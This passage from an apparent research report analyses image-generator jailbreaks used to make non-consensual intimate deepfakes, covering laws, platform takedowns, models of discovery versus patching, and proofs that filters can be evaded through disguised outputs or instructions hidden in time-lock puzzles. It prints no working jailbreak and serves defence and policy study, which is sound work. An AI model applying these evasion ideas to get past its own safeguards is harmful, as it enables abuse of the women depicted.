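The arrest of Telegram's co-founder, Pavel Durov, in France in August 2024 may have had wider consequences than any other arrest. Durov denies complicity in crimes on the platform, and the French investigation was still open in April 2026. Telegram announced its cooperation with law enforcement the month after the arrest, and Marjanov and colleagues found that channels then began to close sooner. The timing makes a connection likely, in which case pressure on one company affected those markets more than any single channel ban did.

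Deterrence depends partly on what users believe. In October 2025, one 4chan user asked whether anyone had been arrested under the new American law. Another replied that nobody had, and that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day.

### Which laws cover sharing a jailbreak

Publishing non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, has been a federal crime in the United States since the president signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required websites and apps that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

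The deadline is short by legal standards, but pictures can spread much faster. UN News' *When justice fails* (2026) describes a woman whose doctored images reached thousands of people within minutes and millions within hours. Removal also works only where a site cooperates. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that Website B generally acts on requests and lists more than 700 parties whose material it will not host. Website A offers no way to request removal, and its registration records point to Belize. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, so by the time anyone acts on a complaint, a picture may already be gone from the site but saved on many computers.

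There is no good before-and-after measurement of the removal duty's effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end eight months before the duty began, and those of Medeiros and colleagues end six months before. The only hint comes from 4chan, which closed its busiest board for requests in the month the duty took effect. Open Measures then saw discussion increase on another 4chan board, which looks like displacement.

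The act does not apply to someone who only shares a jailbreak. Medeiros and colleagues point out that it also does not cover people who request images, write guides or advertise nudifying apps. Some users know this, but the 4chan veterans who used private groups to stay outside the law may have been mistaken, since posting in a private group can still count as publication.

Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 American state laws and noted that several criminalise the creation of such images without clearly defining who counts as the creator. A prosecutor might argue that this includes someone who supplied the prompt, but legislators probably meant the person who generated the image.

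British law covers more of the process. It is now a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The ban on asking covers the many group members who leave the work to someone more skilled. In August 2025, a 4chan user told others that AI porn of celebrities was still legal in Britain. That was only partly right even then, because sharing it was already an offence.

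Someone in Britain who shares a jailbreak so that others can make NCII could in principle be guilty of encouraging or assisting that crime under general criminal law. A prosecutor would have to prove what the person intended or believed, which is easier in a group devoted to undressing women in images than in a forum about getting past filters of all kinds. Medeiros and colleagues think that even the stricter British rules do not deter people who distribute tools and guides.

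Under a 2024 EU directive on violence against women, member states have until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then sharing them publicly. The directive does not cover making them privately. According to Euronews (2026), members of the European Parliament have also backed a ban on AI systems that "nudify" images. The ban would target the suppliers of these tools, whom the American act does not cover.

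| Rule | Making an image | Sharing an image | Supplying a nudifying tool | Sharing a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | No | Yes | No | No |
| UK offences on intimate images | Yes, and requesting one | Yes | Possibly, as assistance | Possibly, as assistance |
| EU directive of 2024 | Only if then shared publicly | Yes | Possibly, as assistance | Possibly, as assistance |
| EU ban on nudifying systems, as backed by Parliament | No | No | Yes | Unlikely, since a prompt is not an AI system |

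None of these rules makes posting a jailbreak an offence in itself. Such an offence would be difficult to draft, because an abuser, a security researcher and a journalist testing an announced fix can all post the same text. A law that punished the text regardless of purpose would discourage the people who report flaws, while members of private groups would be hard to catch.

### What displaced activity and what reduced it

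| Measure | Evidence from before and after | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Closing single Telegram groups | Several back within hours; no count of members | Mostly displacement |
| Telegram's cooperation with police | Stolen-data channels closed sooner and grew more slowly | Reduction, in another trade |
| Removing nudifying bots | Replacements appeared soon after 75 removals | Mostly displacement |
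| Reddit's ban of 2018 | New site within a week | Displacement of the makers; effect on others unknown |
| Closing MrDeepfakes, with a new US law | No significant fall on three other sites | No visible reduction overall |
| Civitai's ban on models of real people | Brief rise in sharing on 4chan; some models hard to find | Displacement, with some loss |
| A nudifying app's cut to its rewards | Its mentions on Reddit fell sharply | Less advertising for that app; some displacement |
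| Suits by Microsoft and xAI | Quarrels inside one network; no counts | Unknown |

The measures that only moved people elsewhere removed things that were easy to replace, such as a group name or a bot. The measures that showed signs of a reduction changed conditions for many users at once, either by raising the risk of being banned and identified across all of Telegram or by ending the payments that kept promoters posting. Civitai's removals fall in between, because only skilled users could rebuild what it had removed.

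An exploit group is easy to replace because it needs only a chat and a few persistent members, and its most valuable possession is text that anyone can save. Closing the chat does not stop the jailbreak from working, so a closure alone can at most slow its spread. Closing the chat at the same time as patching the jailbreak could do more, because members would need one another to find a new jailbreak and would have lost their usual place to look for one. No company or platform is known to have tried this against a group that shares image jailbreaks.

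## What theory says about the race between exploits and fixes

Closing a group or patching an exploit achieves little if members can quickly replace what they lost. Nobody has measured how quickly exploit groups do that, but a small model of the delays helps identify which delays matter most.

### One jailbreak at a time

Suppose a group uses one jailbreak until the company patches it, and only then looks for another. On average, the group takes D days to find a jailbreak, and the company takes P days to notice and patch it. Each cycle therefore lasts an average of P + D days, and the group has a working jailbreak for P of them. This means it can get forbidden pictures for a fraction P / (P + D) of the time.

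With the invented values D = 2 and P = 7, the share is 7/9, or 78 percent. If the company halves P to 3.5 days, the share falls to 64 percent. Doubling D to 4 days has the same effect, because the share depends only on the ratio of the two delays. To cut the share to 10 percent, the company would have to patch each jailbreak within about five hours, or make the search for a new one last nine weeks.

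Halving P may do more than the drop from 78 to 64 percent suggests, because the group then needs a new jailbreak every 5.5 days instead of every 9, or about 66 a year instead of 41. If a few persistent members find most of them, some may get tired of it. The formula doesn't include this effect because it treats D as fixed.

### Several jailbreaks at once

Members of a large group can search for jailbreaks in parallel and keep a few in reserve. Suppose they find new ones at random moments, at an average rate of r a day, and each lasts P days on average, independently of the others. On average, rP jailbreaks then work at any moment. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of counts of independent random events, so the chance that none works is e^(−rP).

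With the invented values r = 0.5 and P = 7, the chance that the group has no working jailbreak is e^(−3.5), or about 3 percent. The group finds a jailbreak every two days and the company is just as fast as in the first example, but the group now has a working jailbreak 97 percent of the time instead of 78 percent.

The gap between those two figures depends on how many jailbreaks each patch closes. The 97 percent assumes that each patch closes only one. If each patch instead closed every jailbreak the group had, and patches came every P days on average, the chance that nothing works would be 1/(1 + rP), or 22 percent. This is the first formula with D = 1/r. Real patches probably fall somewhere in between, since a good patch closes related jailbreaks but not unrelated ones.

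The table uses the formula for independent jailbreaks. A gap is a period when no jailbreak works, and a run is an unbroken period when at least one does. The average run lasts (e^(rP) − 1)/r days.

| Invented case | r per day | P in days | Chance that none works | Average gap | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 7 | 3% | 2 days | 64 days |
| Patching twice as fast | 0.5 | 3.5 | 17% | 2 days | 9.5 days |
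| Discovery half as fast | 0.25 | 7 | 17% | 4 days | 19 days |
| Patching seven times as fast | 0.5 | 1 | 61% | 2 days | 1.3 days |
| Broader patches that take twice as long | 0.1 | 14 | 25% | 10 days | 31 days |
| Small secret group | 0.1 | 30 | 5% | 10 days | 191 days |

Faster patching makes the gaps between working jailbreaks more frequent, but not longer. A gap ends when somebody finds a new jailbreak, so if people find them at an average rate r, the average gap is 1/r however quickly the company patches. A two-day gap may stop someone acting on impulse, but it makes little difference to a man who wants a picture of a particular woman and is willing to wait.

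Making jailbreaks harder to find lengthens the periods when the group has none, and broader patches are one way to do this. In the table, broader patches cut the rate of discovery to a fifth. They take 14 days instead of 7, but the group is without a jailbreak 25 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. The company would lose this advantage entirely only if the patches took 35 days, though slower patching would mean more people were harmed while each jailbreak lasted.

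Real discoveries are probably less evenly spread than this. For example, they may cluster after a company launches a new model, with longer gaps at other times.

### Secrecy and the queue for patches

In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) split P for ordinary software into the time the defender takes to notice a flaw, the time the flaw waits in a queue, and the time the repair takes. If the defender notices each flaw at rate δ, new flaws appear at rate γ, and the defender can repair μ flaws a day, the average life of a flaw is 1/δ + 1/(μ − γ).

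To get the seven days used above, suppose the company takes five days to notice a jailbreak, its team can finish one patch a day, and members find a jailbreak every two days. Then P = 5 + 1/(1 − 0.5) = 7. If members become more active and find 0.9 a day, the queue of jailbreaks waiting for a patch grows and P rises to 15 days. A group that searches harder therefore slows patching, unless the company adds staff or automates the work.

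Noticing accounts for most of P in this example. Even if patches took no time, P would still be 5 days and the group would have a working jailbreak 92 percent of the time. Cosandal and colleagues prove that if δ + μ is fixed, a defender does best when δ equals μ − γ. Here that would mean moving effort from patching to noticing, which would cut P from 7 days to 5.7. The result assumes that faster noticing costs the same as faster patching, which may not be true for an image company.

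Secrecy lengthens P because a company takes longer to notice a jailbreak when a small private group gives it fewer similar requests and fewer tip-offs. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mid-2000s study of software flaws, Rescorla distinguishes private exploitation by a small circle from the public exploitation that follows disclosure. He cites an estimate that a secret flaw stays secret for about a month on average, but adds that there is no good data.

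Secrecy has a drawback for the group too, since fewer people can use the jailbreak. If, to use invented numbers again, 1,000 people use a public jailbreak for three days and 50 people use a private one for 60 days, each jailbreak gets 3,000 person-days of use. The longest-lived jailbreak therefore does not necessarily do the most harm.

The worst case is a jailbreak that spreads quickly and still goes unnoticed. In one version of Cosandal and colleagues' model, each attacker attracts others, so the number of attackers can grow exponentially. The expected number of exploits then stays finite only if noticing and patching are each faster than that growth. Otherwise, a few unusually long-lived flaws push the average up without limit. A real group has a limited number of members, so its number of exploits stays finite, but a few overlooked jailbreaks could still account for most of the group's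 pictures.

AI may speed up both attackers and defenders. In the simple formula, doubling r and halving P leaves the result unchanged. But Cosandal and colleagues give a numerical example in which both sides speed up by the same factor and the defenders still lose control, because the number of attackers starts to grow faster than the defenders can notice flaws.

### The price of a broad filter

If a generator receives 10 million requests a day and 10,000 of them are abusive (both figures are invented), a filter with a 1 percent false positive rate would block 99,900 harmless requests a day.

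A company deciding whether to broaden a filter should compare the additional abusive requests it would stop with the additional harmless ones it would block. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are abusive. Its existing filter wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of harmless requests and misses 5 percent of abusive ones, while a broader filter would block 1 percent and miss 2 percent. The broader filter would stop 300 more abusive requests a day but block 89,910 more harmless ones, or about 300 for each additional abusive request stopped.

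That tradeoff could be justified, because a fake nude can do lasting damage to the woman in it, while most people who get a wrong refusal can reword the request. But many of the 300 abusive requests may be repeated attempts by the same few users, and the wrong refusals would especially affect users such as lingerie shops.

The company can block fewer harmless requests by using the broad filter only to select requests for a slower, more accurate check. In this example, the slower check would examine about 110,000 requests a day, or 1.1 percent of the total. If it wrongly blocked 5 percent of the harmless ones it examined, about 5,000 harmless requests would fail each day instead of 99,900. It would also let through some abusive requests that the broad filter alone would have blocked.

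A single block is poor grounds for banning an account, but repeated blocks are much better evidence. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests and its errors are independent, a harmless user who makes ten requests has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being blocked three or more times. If the filter catches 95 percent of abusive requests, someone who sends ten of them will almost certainly be blocked at least three times. But the errors are not independent for the lingerie shops, so a company that automatically banned users for repeated blocks would ban some businesses for doing their ordinary work.

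### Do jailbreaks run out?

So far r has stayed constant. If the stock of jailbreaks is limited and each patch permanently removes some of it, r should fall over the years.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that this process can finish under certain conditions. They assume that a system has N possible attacks, that in each round the defender has at least a chance ε of finding each attack that still works, that every repair succeeds, and that later updates preserve earlier repairs. The chance that at least one attack still works after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

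If there were 1,000 possible attacks and a developer had a 5 percent chance of finding each one every day (both figures are invented), it would need 231 days to have a 99 percent chance of closing them all. Ten times as many attacks would add only 46 days. But if the daily chance of finding each attack were 0.5 percent, reaching the same 99 percent would take more than six years. The number of attacks therefore matters less than how hard the best-hidden ones are to find, which is another reason secrecy helps a group.

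An image company would struggle to meet the other conditions, because a new model may not keep the old one's protection, and new features such as longer conversations and video make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of attacks grows forever, a defender can eventually block each attack even though, at every moment, some attack still works.

Researchers have argued for two decades about whether flaws run out in ordinary software. Rescorla used a public database of security flaws to test whether the rate of discovery fell over time in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear decline. Under assumptions that favoured a decline, half of the flaws would have remained after about two and a half years. He could not rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate, as they would if the supply were practically endless.

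Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), replied with better data on one system, OpenBSD, whose developers put unusual effort into security. They traced each flaw back to the version that introduced it and counted only flaws already present at the start of the seven-and-a-half-year study period. Reports of those flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws.

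The decline was slow. Half of the flaws that people eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) had estimated a faster decline from a smaller dataset, but according to a later note on that paper, readers should use the slower rate.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied OpenBSD over 22 years and the Firefox browser over nine, and concluded that both had become more secure. They also found that newer code was not necessarily safer, so developers can keep adding flaws while others remove old ones.

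It is hard to tell from any of these counts whether there were fewer flaws or people searched less. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not measure search effort. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people fixing flaws in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More flaws may bring in more people, or more people may produce more fixes.

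AI has made it much easier to see how searching affects the number of flaws found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found by an Anthropic model. Some may have been in recent code, but the number suggests that a falling rate of reports was partly due to the limits of human searchers. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) describes a similar jump in Linux, from about 500 fixes per release to nearly 2,000, and attributes it mainly to AI tools, though many of the flaws are minor. If members of exploit groups use AI in the same way, r could rise even if the safeguards get no worse.

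In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and says that defenders can "finally find them all". Saxe (2026) disagrees in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*. He argues that neither programs nor their formal specifications ever state perfectly what people want, so even after a perfect search for errors, people could still disagree about what counts as one.

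Saxe's objection is even stronger for image filters. A request for a picture of a woman on a beach can be innocent or abusive depending on who she is and whether she agreed to it, so a company has to decide how strict its filter should be. Some requests get past the filter because of errors in it, and others because of how strict the company chose to make it.

Learned filters also differ from software in how much a fix changes. A programmer who corrects a faulty line usually leaves the rest of the program alone, and 61 percent of OpenBSD's code had not changed by the end of Ozment and Schechter's study. Retraining a filter can change how it classifies many requests at once. This can block a whole family of jailbreaks, as Peng and colleagues did for text using single examples, but it can also reopen old ones. Most of the later text jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues studied resembled earlier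 ones, which suggests that the ideas that work against an unchanged image generator may eventually run out, though companies seldom leave a generator unchanged for long enough to test this.

Companies that host image generators have one clear advantage over software makers, because they can fix a flaw without disclosing it and the fix reaches every user at once. Rescorla doubted the value of finding flaws largely because announcing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, while many users take months to install the fix. He noted that the calculation changes if a maker can fix flaws without disclosing them.

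### Proofs that some filters must fail

Some computer scientists have proved that filtering has limits patching cannot remove. The proofs concern language models, and how much they apply to image generators depends on their assumptions.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter therefore cannot reliably recognise every harmful program that a chatbot might write. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so does not strictly apply to real computers. It also has little bearing on images, because they do not run as programs.

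Their next result does apply to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can disguise its answer in a way that the user can reverse but the filter can't. Any forbidden answer could then be made to look harmless. Since the filter can't distinguish disguised answers from harmless ones, it is certain to stop forbidden content only if it blocks everything. Glukhov and colleagues add that a user may be able to assemble something forbidden from separately permitted answers if he already knows how they fit together.

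In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on filters that check prompts. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known, large amount of computation to solve. They construct a model that solves a puzzle hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt and follows the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.

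The theorem shows only that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues concede that theirs may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have appeared in real systems before, such as the one that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. The theorem's assumption about speed also applies less to a company that pays for enough computing power to run a monitor as capable as the generator.

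Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it applies only when harm is hard to recognise. They write that output filters are "trivial to construct" when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful.

Explicit nudity in a finished picture mostly meets that condition, so a company can block it even when a hidden instruction gets past the prompt check. Disguised outputs are also less of a problem if the company checks the image model's picture before any other part of the system can alter it. Existing detectors make mistakes, but these proofs don't show that the mistakes are unavoidable.

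Consent is different because a picture contains no record of it, so more computing power would not help a filter detect it. A company can avoid the problem with a rule it can enforce without knowing whether anyone consented, such as a ban on all sexualised edits of uploaded photographs. That would also block people who want such pictures of themselves.

Even where the proofs apply, they show only that some jailbreak exists, which in the simple model means that r cannot be zero. They don't show whether members will need two days or 200 years to find the next one, which matters much more to the people whose photographs the members use.

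### Raising the effort

An imperfect safeguard can therefore be useful if defeating it takes more effort than most users will spend. Glukhov and colleagues make a similar argument when they recommend treating filtering as a security problem, in which access controls and user monitoring reduce a risk that nobody can eliminate.

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people want a forbidden picture, and 9,000 of them will give up after five failed attempts, 900 after 50 and 100 after 1,000. If each attempt independently has a 50 percent chance of success, about 9,700 people get a picture. If a better safeguard cuts that chance to 0.5 percent, only about 520 do. Nearly all of the 100 most determined people still succeed, but the total falls by about 95 percent.

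An exploit group can undo this. If one of the determined users posts a jailbreak that works half the time, everyone who sees it is back at the original odds. The safeguard's effect then depends on how often the group has a jailbreak to share. With the earlier values of r = 0.5 and P = 7, if all 10,000 people tried on a random day and could see the group's posts, about 9,400 would succeed on average. If the company cut P to one day, the average would be about 4,100. Better safeguards and faster patches therefore support each other, because safeguards make individual attempts fail and patches limit how long others can copy a success.

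A defender's effort can also discourage attackers from searching for jailbreaks. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a game in which the defender first decides how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. In a simplified version, a seller looks for a jailbreak only if he expects to earn more from it than the search costs him. If a working jailbreak earns him 10 euros a day in commissions and finding one takes 50 euros' worth of his time, the search is worthwhile when patches take 7 days, since he earns 70 euros, but not when they take 3.5, since he earns only 35. Here, halving P would help the defender far more than the formulas with a constant r predict.

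That reasoning fits people who sell pictures better than it fits the 4chan players, who enjoyed the search itself. Majumdar and Chavan also found in numerical experiments that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely. A patch released a day later does not help a woman whose picture someone has already made.

Nudifying bots also limit what patching can achieve. Once a hosted generator is harder to misuse than a bot, further safeguards on the generator will stop only people who would not look for a bot, pay for it or trust it with a photograph.
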